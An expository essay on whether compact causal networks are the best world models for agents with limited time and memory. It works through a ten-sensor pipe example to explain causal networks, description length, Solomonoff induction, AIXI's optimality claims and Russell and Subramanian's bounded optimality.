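# Are compact causal models the best way for an agent with limited resources to represent its world?

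## The claim and the concepts needed to judge it

A world model is information an agent holds that lets it predict the effects of its actions. Someone who knows that a full kettle takes four minutes to boil has a small piece of one. Researchers have argued for decades about what form a world model should take and whether capable behaviour requires one. One answer is that an agent with little time and memory should represent its surroundings as a network of causes and effects, keep the description of that network short, and accept errors where precision would take too much time or memory. The strong form of this answer includes the further claim that this is close to the best such an agent can do.

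Ben Goertzel's *Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference* (2020) states the idea most directly. Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence, suggests that real minds may work in large part by modelling their environments, and choosing their actions, as "approximate and compactly represented" algorithmic Markov networks. An algorithmic Markov network is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Given its direct causes, each object in the graph shares no further algorithmic information with anything that is not one of its direct or indirect effects. (Algorithmic information measures content by the length of computer programs.) Goertzel presents the link between such networks and good guessing as an unproven conjecture, and he adds that an agent will sometimes do better to learn other kinds of patterns. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*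 (2021), he writes that any intelligent system will do well to approximate such models, "explicitly or implicitly". This is much weaker than claiming that they are "the best possible representation". Whether anyone can defend the stronger claim depends on what "compact", "causal" and "best" mean.

### Agents and environments

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. For example, a thermostat is an agent whose environment is the room around it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard description of how the two interact. At each step, the environment is in some state. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of that state, and picks an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities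 that depend on the old state and the action. The agent's rule for picking actions is called its policy.

These state changes form a Markov process, in which the next state depends on the present state and not on earlier ones. In snakes and ladders, for example, the next square depends on the present square and the die, not on how the counter got there. Whether a process is Markov depends on what the state includes. In a card game without reshuffling, the odds for the next card depend on all the cards already dealt, so the process is Markov if the state lists those cards but not if it includes only the card now face up.

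Zhu complains that people use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and even policies. A narrower definition is more useful here. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation, within a stated error, of the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. A description of the present state alone does not qualify, and an agent that knew where every object was but not how any of them would respond to a push could not plan.

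### Ten sensors along a pipe

Suppose an agent watches ten on/off sensors along a pipe. Each sensor after the first responds only to the one just upstream, usually copying its reading but sometimes showing the opposite. How many numbers must the agent store to know the probability of every pattern of readings?

If it doesn't use the layout of the pipe, it needs a table with one probability for each pattern of readings. Ten sensors with two possible readings each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Because the probabilities add up to one, the last follows from the others, so the table holds 1,023 free numbers.

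With the layout, the agent needs only 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 numbers. Sensor 1 takes one number, the probability that it is on. Each of the nine others takes two, the probability that it is on when its neighbour is on and the probability that it is on when its neighbour is off. The gap widens fast as sensors are added. With twenty sensors, a table would need 1,048,575 numbers and a chain would need 39.

The chain is a small Bayesian network, a directed graph without cycles that has a probability rule for each variable given its parents (the variables with arrows pointing straight at it). Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the usual definition, which is that the joint distribution breaks up into one factor per variable:

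P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × P(v₂ | pa₂) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

The term paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of variable i. For the pipe, this becomes P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(s₁₀ | s₉). If sensor 1 is on half the time and each later sensor matches the one before it with probability 0.9, all ten are on with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.19. Ten unconnected sensors, each on half the time, would all be on in about one snapshot in a thousand.

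The graph needs fewer numbers only because some arrows are missing. If every sensor depended directly on all the sensors upstream of it, the agent would need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 numbers, as many as without the graph. Each missing arrow is also an assumption about the world that could be wrong. If sensors 3 and 8 share a power supply that nobody knows about, they will fail together more often than the chain allows, and the agent will get wrong answers from the 19 numbers however carefully it estimates them.

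### What makes a network causal

So far the arrows have only organised a table of probabilities. Reversing every arrow, so that the chain runs from sensor 10 back to sensor 1, gives another Bayesian network with 19 numbers that fits the readings exactly as well.

The two chains part company when someone reaches in. An intervention sets or alters a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. An engineer who jams sensor 5 in the "on" position has intervened on it. A causal network is a Bayesian network that also predicts the results of interventions, and the recipe that Richens and Everitt state for this is the truncated factorisation:

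P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over the variables outside x, if v agrees with x; otherwise 0

In other words, we delete the factor for any variable the engineer has set, substitute the value she chose, and leave every other factor unchanged. For the jammed sensor, the deleted factor is P(s₅ | s₄). Sensor 5 no longer depends on sensor 4, so its reading is no longer evidence about sensor 4.

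| Situation | Chance that sensor 4 is on | Chance that sensor 6 is on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent sees that sensor 5 is on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The engineer forces sensor 5 on | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The reversed chain's prediction for the forced case | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An agent with the reversed chain would be wrong about what happens on both sides of the jammed sensor. It could not have discovered this from any number of passive snapshots, because both chains fit them equally well. The chains are also equally short, so "compact" and "causal" are separate requirements, and here preferring the more compact model would not help the agent find the causal one.

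An intervention can also change a sensor's behaviour without jamming it. If the engineer repairs sensor 5 so that it matches its neighbour with probability 0.99, the agent replaces the factor P(s₅ | s₄) and keeps the rest. Much of the practical appeal of causal networks is that a local change in the world requires only a local change in the model. In the full table, the same repair would change all 1,024 entries.

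### Measuring length in bits

"Compact" needs a unit, and all the measures in use count bits. They do not count the same thing, though.

The entropy of a random source is the average number of bits that an outcome conveys. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict. One snapshot of the pipe has an entropy of 1 + 9 × 0.47, or about 5.2 bits, compared with 10 bits for ten unconnected sensors.

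The Kolmogorov complexity of a single object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the object and then stops. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is "0001" repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. The third has about four 0s for every 1, and its complexity lies in between. Its entropy is about 0.72 bits per symbol, so a program of about 7,200 bits should be enough to print it.

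A message's Kolmogorov complexity can exceed its source's entropy by any amount. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, yet each message can be arbitrarily complex. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two novels to send. A receiver who already owns both needs only one bit to identify the novel, but a program that prints either from scratch must contain roughly the whole book. However, the expected Kolmogorov complexity of a source's messages equals the source's entropy to within a constant that depends on the source.

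No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every input, which makes it awkward for an agent with limited resources to use. Its value also depends on the choice of programming language. That choice changes the value by at most a fixed constant, but Grünwald notes that this guarantee is of little use with small samples. Agents and statisticians can instead use a restricted substitute called description length. It is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data with that model's help, which Grünwald writes as L(H) + L(D|H). The second term is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the data, so a better fit means a shorter code.

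Suppose we have 1,000 independent snapshots of the pipe, and 8 bits are enough to write down each probability. The 8-bit assumption favors the full table, because many of its entries are tiny.

- A plain list of the readings takes 10,000 bits.
- The chain takes 19 × 8 = 152 bits for the model and about 5,220 for the data, or roughly 5,400 in all.
- The full table takes 1,023 × 8 = 8,184 bits for the model and, if its entries are right, the same 5,220 for the data. The total is about 13,400, which is worse than having no model.

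With a million snapshots, the table's extra 8,000 bits would be less than 0.2% of a total of more than five million. The chain's advantage in description length therefore matters most when data are scarce. An agent that is short of memory has a further reason to prefer the chain, which takes less space to store however much data there is.

Using 8 bits per number was a choice, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the level of precision affects the trade-off between the two parts. Grünwald's more basic worry is that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so "the shortest model" means little until someone has chosen a code.

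### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that agents should use compact causal models could mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

The mildest claim is that such a model is sufficient for good action. Showing this requires specifying the model, explaining how to derive a policy from it, and proving a limit on how badly that policy can do. The usual measure of performance is regret, the shortfall between what an agent achieves and what the best possible policy would achieve. An agent that succeeds 80 times in 100 where the best policy would succeed 90 times has a regret of 0.1 per attempt. Richens and Everitt prove sufficiency for decisions that do not themselves alter the environment, such as a diagnosis. If every probability in the agent's causal model is within a small error of the truth, the model determines a policy whose regret grows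 only in proportion to that error. The theorem shows that the model contains enough information to determine a good policy. It does not limit the time the agent may need to work that policy out, which matters just as much when the agent's resources are limited.

A stronger claim is that the compact causal model is the best choice under a resource limit. Supporting it requires fixing the limit, the environments and the tasks, then showing that no alternative within that limit does better. A single better alternative would refute the claim, and such alternatives are easy to find when the tasks are narrow. If the agent's only task is to sound an alarm when sensor 10 goes off, it can do so perfectly by following that one rule, and it doesn't need the 19 numbers.

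If that job seems too narrow, the agent can be asked to answer any question of the form "if the engineer forces this sensor on (or off), how likely is that other one to be on?" There are 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 such questions, so a plain list of answers takes 180 numbers, and the chain needs far less memory. But the list gives each answer in a single lookup, while using the chain means working along the pipe, which takes up to nine steps for the effect of sensor 1 on sensor 10. An agent with plenty of memory and no time might be right to prefer the list. So even in this toy case, which representation is best depends on which resource is scarce.

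Goertzel's 2020 proposal is advice about how a mind should model its world, so it belongs with this bolder claim, though in a softer form. However, Goertzel does not compare alternatives under a fixed resource budget, and instead uses limited resources to explain why real minds must approximate.

The third claim is that every capable agent must have such a model. Examples cannot establish this, because the claim covers agents that nobody has built. Humans are weak evidence too. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, stresses that humans are the only available instance of general intelligence, and so asks whether each candidate requirement is one that any general intelligence would need or one that humans merely happen to have. A proof has to start from performance alone and show that a model follows from it. Such theorems exist, but they depend heavily on their conditions.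 Even the best of them would leave the bolder claim open, since a model that every capable agent must have somewhere need not be the best form in which to store what it knows.

### Models on paper and models in behaviour

The word "have" is also ambiguous. An agent has an explicit model if it stores the model, for example as a file of 19 probabilities, and consults it when making decisions. It has an implicit model if an observer can work out the model from the agent's behavior.

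In the pipe example, an observer could offer the agent a choice between two bets. One pays if sensor 6 is on after the engineer forces sensor 5 on, and the other pays the same prize with a known probability q. The observer raises q slowly from zero. An agent that chooses well will switch to the second bet when q passes 0.9, which tells the observer one of the chain's numbers without any inspection of the agent's internals. An observer who knows the order of the sensors can recover all nineteen numbers with eighteen such questions and one about sensor 1. The agent itself might store the chain, the list of 180 answers, or a neural network that nobody can read.

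This bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a reason to doubt that learning can avoid world models. They prove that a capable agent's policy encodes a model, but leave open whether the agent uses that model to plan. Brooks could therefore accept the result and keep most of his view about how to build robots. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which extends the theorem, likewise describes implicit models in agents that have no explicit one.

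In his 2021 survey, Goertzel applies the distinction to AIXItl, a theoretical agent that searches every program up to a given length and running time for the one with the highest expected reward. He observes that AIXItl does not explicitly model the world, but its actions may still be consistent with a certain kind of world model. In his 2020 paper, he similarly describes his suggestions as statements about how one can represent a mind mathematically, and allows that some other format may store the same content more compactly.

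That concession matters for the word "compact", because a memory limit restricts what the agent physically stores. An observer can recover the same nineteen numbers from the agent's bets whether the agent stores nineteen numbers or a billion, so a short extracted model is no evidence that the agent saved memory. If the claim is about saving memory, it has to be about explicit models, or at least about the size of whatever the agent uses in their place.

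## Choosing a simplicity prior: what Solomonoff induction guarantees

When an agent has only begun to watch its pipe, many models fit what it has seen, and it must decide how much to trust each one. A simplicity prior settles this in advance by giving more weight to models with shorter descriptions. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, published the most thoroughly studied simplicity prior in 1964. Theorems about this prior are the strongest formal support for the idea that compact models make good guesses.

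### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's hypotheses are computer programs. We first fix a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer when given the right instructions. In effect this is a choice of programming language. Each program that prints a stream of bits is then one hypothesis about what the agent will observe, and prediction takes four steps:

1. Give every program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
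2. Run the programs and discard any whose output contradicts the readings so far.
3. Rescale the weights of the survivors so that they add up to one.
4. Add up the weights of the survivors that print "on" next. The total is the probability that the next reading is "on".

Each program's weight is the probability that coin tosses would produce it. If we feed the machine random bits, the chance that the first ten spell out a particular ten-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* defines the whole mixture this way, as the probability that the machine's output starts with the observed data when its input comes from fair coin flips.

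Suppose the agent watches only sensor 10, which has been on three times in a row. On a real machine, infinitely many programs would fit these observations, but suppose only three do.

| Surviving program | Length | Share of the weight | Next reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always on | 10 bits | 0.80 | on |
| Off at every fourth reading | 12 bits | 0.20 | off |
| On three times, then off for good | 20 bits | 0.001 | off |

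The weights are in the ratio 1,024 : 256 : 1, so the agent expects "on" with probability 0.80. If the sensor reads "off", "always on" is ruled out and the probability of "off at every fourth reading" rises to 256/257, or about 0.996.

Each of these programs prints one fixed stream, but the pipe is noisy. The mixture handles the noise by giving shorter programs more weight. A program can contain the chain's 19 numbers and a coded list of the moments when a sensor failed to copy its neighbour. There is such a program for every possible list, and likelier lists have shorter codes. Together, these programs give each stream roughly the probability that the chain gives it, up to a constant factor.

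We can also mix probability distributions directly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of agents that learn alongside other agents, does this by giving the i-th distribution on a fixed list the weight 2^(−K(i)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) presents a theorem that the two constructions produce the same family of predictors. In both, the probabilities of "on" and "off" can add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print a few bits and then nothing more.

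### The bound on total error

Everything the mixture guarantees follows from a property called dominance. Write M(x) for the probability that the mixture gives to a string of readings x, and μ(x) for the true probability. Hutter states dominance as

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ) − O(1)) × μ(x)

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, and O(1) is a constant that depends on the machine but not on the data. The inequality holds because μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, and the others can only add to the total.

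Taking logarithms turns this into a statement about loss. A predictor's log loss is the sum, over all its predictions, of −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any rival predictor a machine can run by less than the length of a program that makes the universal machine imitate the rival. The bound holds for every sequence, however long.

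Solomonoff's best-known theorem concerns squared error. In Hutter's version, where the sum runs over all time steps and over both possible readings,

expected total of (M(reading | past) − μ(reading | past))² < ln 2 × K(μ) + O(1)

The proof splits the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) into one term per prediction. Dominance limits the sum of these terms to K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The expected size of each term is at least twice the squared error in the probability of "on", so the total squared error for "on" is at most half that limit. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) gives this halved bound as ½ ln(1/w), where w is the weight of a true hypothesis. Hutter's bound has no ½ because his sum includes the errors for both "on" and "off".

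Suppose a 200-bit program computes the pipe's true probabilities. Leaving the constant aside, the expected total squared error for "on" is at most 0.5 × 0.693 × 200, or about 69. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so the agent should expect no more than about 6,900 predictions that are off by 0.1 or more over its whole life. A million snapshots of ten sensors require ten million predictions, so it should expect fewer than one in a thousand to be that far off.

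This result assumes only that some program computes the true probabilities. The readings don't have to be independent, and the process doesn't have to be Markov. But the result limits the total error without limiting when the errors occur, so an agent that lives for only a few hundred readings could keep making errors its whole life without exceeding the limit.

Leike (2016) shows in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that, on a sequence without noise, Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1.4 errors per bit of any program that generates the sequence. If sensor 10 is always on, the ten-bit program generates its readings, so the agent makes at most 14 mistakes. Leike adds that the mixture's confidence still approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function. This is because "on until the millionth reading, then off" is not much longer than "always on", so it keeps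 a noticeable share of the weight until the millionth reading has passed.

### AIXI and its claims to optimality

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent, combines it with decision-making. The hypotheses are now programs that take the agent's actions as input and print its observations and rewards. AIXI works out what each surviving program would return for each possible course of action, averages the rewards using the programs' weights, and takes the first action of the best plan. In Hutter's notation, where y is an action, x an observation, r a reward and m the last step that counts, the choice at step k is

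yₖ = arg max over yₖ of Σ over xₖ … max over yₘ of Σ over xₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(xₖ … xₘ | history and actions)

Here ξ is the mixture over environments. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses each action after seeing the results of earlier ones.

In that early paper, Hutter's main claim was that AIXI is "universally optimal", meaning that no program could solve or learn tasks in significantly fewer rounds of interaction. He did not prove this, but expected it to be true by analogy with prediction. He also acknowledged that no useful limit on AIXI's losses can depend on the environment's complexity alone. For example, suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a lifetime of reward and the other to none, and can never turn back. A few bits describe this environment, but an agent that chooses the wrong door loses all future reward.

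Hutter later proved some narrower results. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. It also has the highest average reward across all computable environments, weighted by the prior, a property called balanced Pareto optimality. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed that average as a measure of intelligence. Hutter also proved that the agent eventually does as well as the best policy for its environment, but only for restricted classes of environments.

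Even taken at face value, Pareto optimality guarantees little about how well an agent performs in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because an agent that starts with knowledge of Earth would drive better. AIXI is still Pareto optimal, because that agent would do worse in some other environment.

### Changing the language

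If the three programs are rewritten in another language where "always on" takes 15 bits and the others keep their lengths, the weights become 32 : 256 : 1 and the share of "always on" falls from 0.80 to about 0.11. After the same three readings, the agent now expects the sensor to turn off.

Defenders reply that, by the invariance theorem, a change of language can alter a Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of an interpreter that lets one machine run programs written for another. The extra loss in the example is indeed small. If the fourth reading is "on", the agent with the unlucky language loses 3.2 bits on that prediction instead of 0.3. After that, both agents have only "always on" left, so they agree.

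How reassuring this is depends on the size of the constant. Hutter argued that in real-sized problems the environment's complexity is far greater than the constant, so the choice of machine matters only marginally. But Leike writes that the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every machine. Sterkenburg makes the related point that the order of choices matters. The difference in complexity per symbol vanishes if we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, but it can be as large as we like if we fix the sequence before choosing the machines. This is Grünwald's worry about small samples again, and it always applies to an agent with a limited life.

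When an agent acts on its predictions, a difference of a few bits in the prior can keep it on a poor policy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this with a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, however poor. The prior adds extra weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold is set at 0.1. While the agent follows the policy, this environment has about 0.91 of the weight, so the agent values any deviation at 0.09 at most. It will therefore follow the policy for as long as it expects to earn more than 0.1, even if another policy would earn 1. Following the policy also produces no evidence against the zero-reward environment, because its observations are identical to the normal environment's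 until the agent deviates.

Programs from the original machine need at most 4 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. This change would make a predictor lose at most 4 bits over its whole life, but an agent might never recover from it. In the pipe example, a dogmatic prior could make the agent treat touching any sensor as disastrous. The agent would then never jam a sensor, so it would never learn which way the causal arrows point.

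Leike and Hutter also show that Pareto optimality cannot distinguish between policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival policy acts differently from a given policy in some situation, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action there and 0 forever after the rival's, so the rival cannot do at least as well in every environment. Balanced Pareto optimality does rank policies, but the ranking depends on the choice of machine, and a suitable choice can put the policy of doing nothing arbitrarily close to the top.

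Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural. Restricting the choice to natural machines might avoid the problem, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010, Markus Müller tried to average over machines according to how easily they imitate one another, but that average does not exist. Requiring short interpreters to and from a reference machine doesn't solve the problem either, because the reference machine must itself be chosen.

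A more promising reply is to change how the agent explores. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and acts on it for a while. Leike proves in his thesis that an agent exploring this way eventually earns as much as the best policy. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, its average regret per step shrinks to zero. An environment where a pipe can burst does not meet that condition, and neither result limits how long convergence takes.

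### Whether simplicity does the work

Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that Solomonoff's bounds do not justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, although people often read them that way. In his view, the theory's real assumption is effectiveness, roughly that the patterns worth learning are ones a computation can capture.

His 2026 chapter attributes the guarantee to dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis start with some positive weight. Equal weights on the three programs would limit the agent's extra loss to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, whichever program is right. The length-based shares limit it to 0.3 bits if "always on" is right and to 10.3 bits if "on three times, then off for good" is right. Favouring short programs helps only if short programs are right more often, which a justification of Occam's razor would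 have to show. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* lists a theorem that gives the chapter's view some support: some predictors have the same optimality properties as Solomonoff's without being Solomonoff priors.

Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, though. There are infinitely many programs and their weights cannot add up to more than one, so at most a million can have a weight of a millionth or more. In any language, all sufficiently long programs must get less than that. But this doesn't determine the order of the first million, and a limited agent may never consider any others.

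Solomonoff proposed his method as a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any predictor we can run counts as an approximation under some choice of machine and limits, so the advice to approximate it excludes none of them. He makes the same complaint about a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues found that certain neural networks favour functions with short compressed descriptions. He accepts that this bias may be significant, but sees no reason to treat it as a stand-in for a universal one.

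In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) argues against preferring short hypotheses. He measures a hypothesis's weakness by the number of statements compatible with it, so a weak hypothesis rules out little. In his counterexample, a one-symbol rule and a two-symbol rule both fit the known cases, but the first is compatible with two of the six complete statements in the language and the second with four, so the longer rule is weaker. Bennett proves that if all tasks are equally likely, choosing the weakest rule that fits the known cases gives the best chance of handling new ones.

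He also ran an experiment in which a program wrote out all sixteen 4-bit inputs for binary addition or multiplication, each with its 4-bit answer, and chose one bit position to hide. The program learned from some of these strings, then tried to restore the hidden bit in all sixteen. The table gives the share of trials in which it restored every one.

| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest rule | Shortest rule |
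| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Addition | 10 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Addition | 14 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Multiplication | 6 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Multiplication | 10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Multiplication | 14 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Bennett summarises this as 1.1 to 5 times the success rate. The fivefold figure compares 0.05 with 0.01, so a different result in a few trials would change the ratio a lot, and the gap for addition with six examples is well within the margin of error. The results for fourteen examples are much more convincing. Still, the tests use 8-bit puzzles in one logical language, and the method that did worse picks a single shortest rule, whereas Solomonoff's mixture keeps every rule that fits the data.

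The theorem depends heavily on its assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Under that assumption, an agent can't learn from the cases it has seen which further answers are correct, so it does best to rule out as little as possible. An agent that expects its surroundings to be regular has good reason to reject the assumption. Solomonoff's bound doesn't need it. Bennett's result does not contradict the bound, because the bound allows many errors over fourteen examples.

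Bennett (2024) argues in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* that any constraint can take a short form in a suitable language, and that short hypotheses will generalise well in a language that gives weak constraints short forms. This would explain why simplicity so often seems to work. In his 2025 doctoral thesis, he still holds that simplicity is a property of a hypothesis's form and generalisation a property of its function. A defender of simplicity priors could accept all this and recommend choosing a language that gives weak constraints short forms. How well short hypotheses generalise would then depend on the choice of language, just as the length of "always on" did when it grew from 10 bits to 15.

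### Why no computer can run the mixture

The second step of Solomonoff's recipe discards programs that contradict the data. Some programs compute for a very long time before they print the next bit, and others never print it. No general procedure can distinguish the two, so an agent can't know whether a program that hasn't printed the bit yet will eventually match the readings. By running more programs for longer, the agent can raise its estimate of M(x) towards the true value, but it never learns how far below that value the estimate still is.

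Predictions are even harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such estimates and can rise or fall as the calculation continues. Sterkenburg shows that the approximations converge, but each may be no better than the one before.

Every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable pattern, however clever its algorithm. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by computing its prediction at each step and outputting whichever reading it gave a probability of 0.5 or less. This sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor loses at least one bit on every reading, while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing. A real agent therefore has to give up on some patterns in order to learn others.

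The usual response is to cap the running time and call the result an approximation. This gives up the guarantee for all computable sources, and Sterkenburg notes that two capped versions may not agree even in the long run. That undermines the earlier defence of the choice of language, which relied on long-run agreement.

Leike describes a computable alternative, the speed prior, which penalises a program's running time as well as its length. Its guarantee covers sources whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data). The limit on extra errors grows with the logarithm of the number of observations instead of staying constant. For an agent with little time, this guarantee seems more relevant than Solomonoff's, though the agent must still do a great deal of computing.

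AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike proves that even an endless series of improving approximations cannot in general settle on its exact choices, though it can settle on nearly as good ones. Hutter reports that capping the mixture's running time is suitable for prediction but fails for AIXI, and his bounded agent AIXItl uses a different construction.

### Short programs without causes

Suppose the pump runs on a timer and the ten sensors cycle through the same three snapshots. A very short program can store those 30 bits and print them in a loop. It predicts every reading perfectly and takes far less space than the chain's 152 bits of probabilities, so it gets much more weight. But no part of the program represents sensor 5 or the link between sensors 5 and 6. When the engineer jams sensor 5, the loop keeps printing the old pattern. The agent then has to discard the whole program, whereas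 with a causal network it would only have to change one factor.

Program length cannot rule out the reversed chain either. An agent like AIXI, whose hypotheses take actions as input, can rule it out by jamming a sensor and checking whether anything upstream changes, provided that its prior doesn't prevent it from trying. Even then, the remaining program could be tangled code that happens to give the right answer for every action the agent can take, rather than a set of separate mechanisms. We need a further assumption about how the parts of the world share information, such as the algorithmic Markov condition, to get from short programs to networks of causes.

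## Defining "best" when time and memory are limited

A salesman who has to visit twenty cities and return home can choose among about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. If he knows the distances and thinking takes no time or memory, the problem is trivial, because he can compare every route before he leaves. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter concedes that his theory "solves" the problem this way and that the solution is unacceptable in practice.

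A definition of "best" for a limited agent must therefore account for the time and memory that thinking uses. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and the proposals disagree even in simple cases. Suppose one of the sensors on the pipe has failed, and an agent earns a reward of 1 for identifying it. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes 10 seconds, while Agent B succeeds with probability 0.7 and takes 2 seconds. Which agent is better depends on how the definition weighs accuracy against time.

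### The best program a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* begins with the problems in older definitions of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, but no program can do this in a nontrivial environment, because working out the action takes time. A weaker definition requires only that the agent eventually find the action that was right when it started thinking, so a chess program can meet it and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A third definition requires the agent to choose the best computations to run before each decision, but that choice is often harder than the decision itself.

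Their alternative is bounded optimality, which compares whole programs:

best program = arg max over programs l that machine M can run of V(l, M, E)

V is the expected utility of running program l on M in the environments E, weighted by their probabilities. Slow thinking lowers V without a separate penalty, because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. Some program always has the highest V, because a machine with limited memory can hold only a finite number of programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, for example, can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected score at tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

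This definition depends only on an agent's behaviour. Russell and Subramanian expect that the best procedure may be "neither elegant nor illuminating", so a bounded-optimal agent need not contain a causal network or any other explicit model.

The first proven results apply to a simple machine that runs a fixed sequence of procedures and acts on the best answer it has. With a known deadline, the best program is the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second of running time instead lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest accuracy after that deduction. Under these rules, agents A and B compare as follows.

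| How time counts | Value of A | Value of B | Better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline at 10 seconds | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Deadline at 5 seconds | 0 | 0.70 | B |
| Each second costs 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.68 | A |
| Each second costs 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Deadline at a random moment in the first 20 seconds | 0.45 | 0.63 | B |

With the random deadline, a third program does better than both. It runs B's procedure and then A's, and gives the best answer it has when the deadline arrives. That is B's answer from 2 to 12 seconds and A's after that, so the program averages 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.71.

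Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a simulated mail sorter, which must read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. They gave it forty neural networks with different running times and assumed slower networks read more accurately. A letter goes to the reject bin if no network has finished reading it when the next one arrives. Performance peaked at about six letters a minute, where the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

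The accuracies came from a formula, so the 7% figure is weak evidence about real sorting machines. The proof also establishes optimality only among sequences built from the available networks. Proving that a compact causal network is bounded-optimal would require comparing it with every other program the machine could run, including lookup tables and tangled code.

The search for the agent's best program also doesn't count against the agent's limited time and memory. In the mail sorter, a designer does that work in advance. Russell and Subramanian analyse learning, but their learning algorithm runs outside the agent. If it finds procedures within 0.02 of the best and estimates their quality to within 0.01, then with high probability the resulting agent loses at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04.

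### Allowing a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is hard to prove for richer machines, so Russell and Subramanian also define an asymptotic version. A program l meets it if some constant k makes the following true for every rival l′ and every sufficiently complex environment class:

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

V\* is the worst result over environments of complexity n, and kM is the same machine with k times the speed or memory. The program needs only a constant-factor increase in speed or memory to match any other program.

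With this allowance, one program can handle many kinds of time pressure. It runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on. If only A's and B's procedures were available, it would do nothing for the first deadline, run B's procedure three times and then run A's, and the whole sequence would take 16 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, it produces B's answer after half a second and A's after 4 seconds. The original machine can't produce either answer that soon, so the combined program on the faster machine does at least as well as either procedure on the original, whenever the deadline falls. In the mail simulation, a program like this on a machine four times as fast beat the specially tailored programs at every arrival rate tested.

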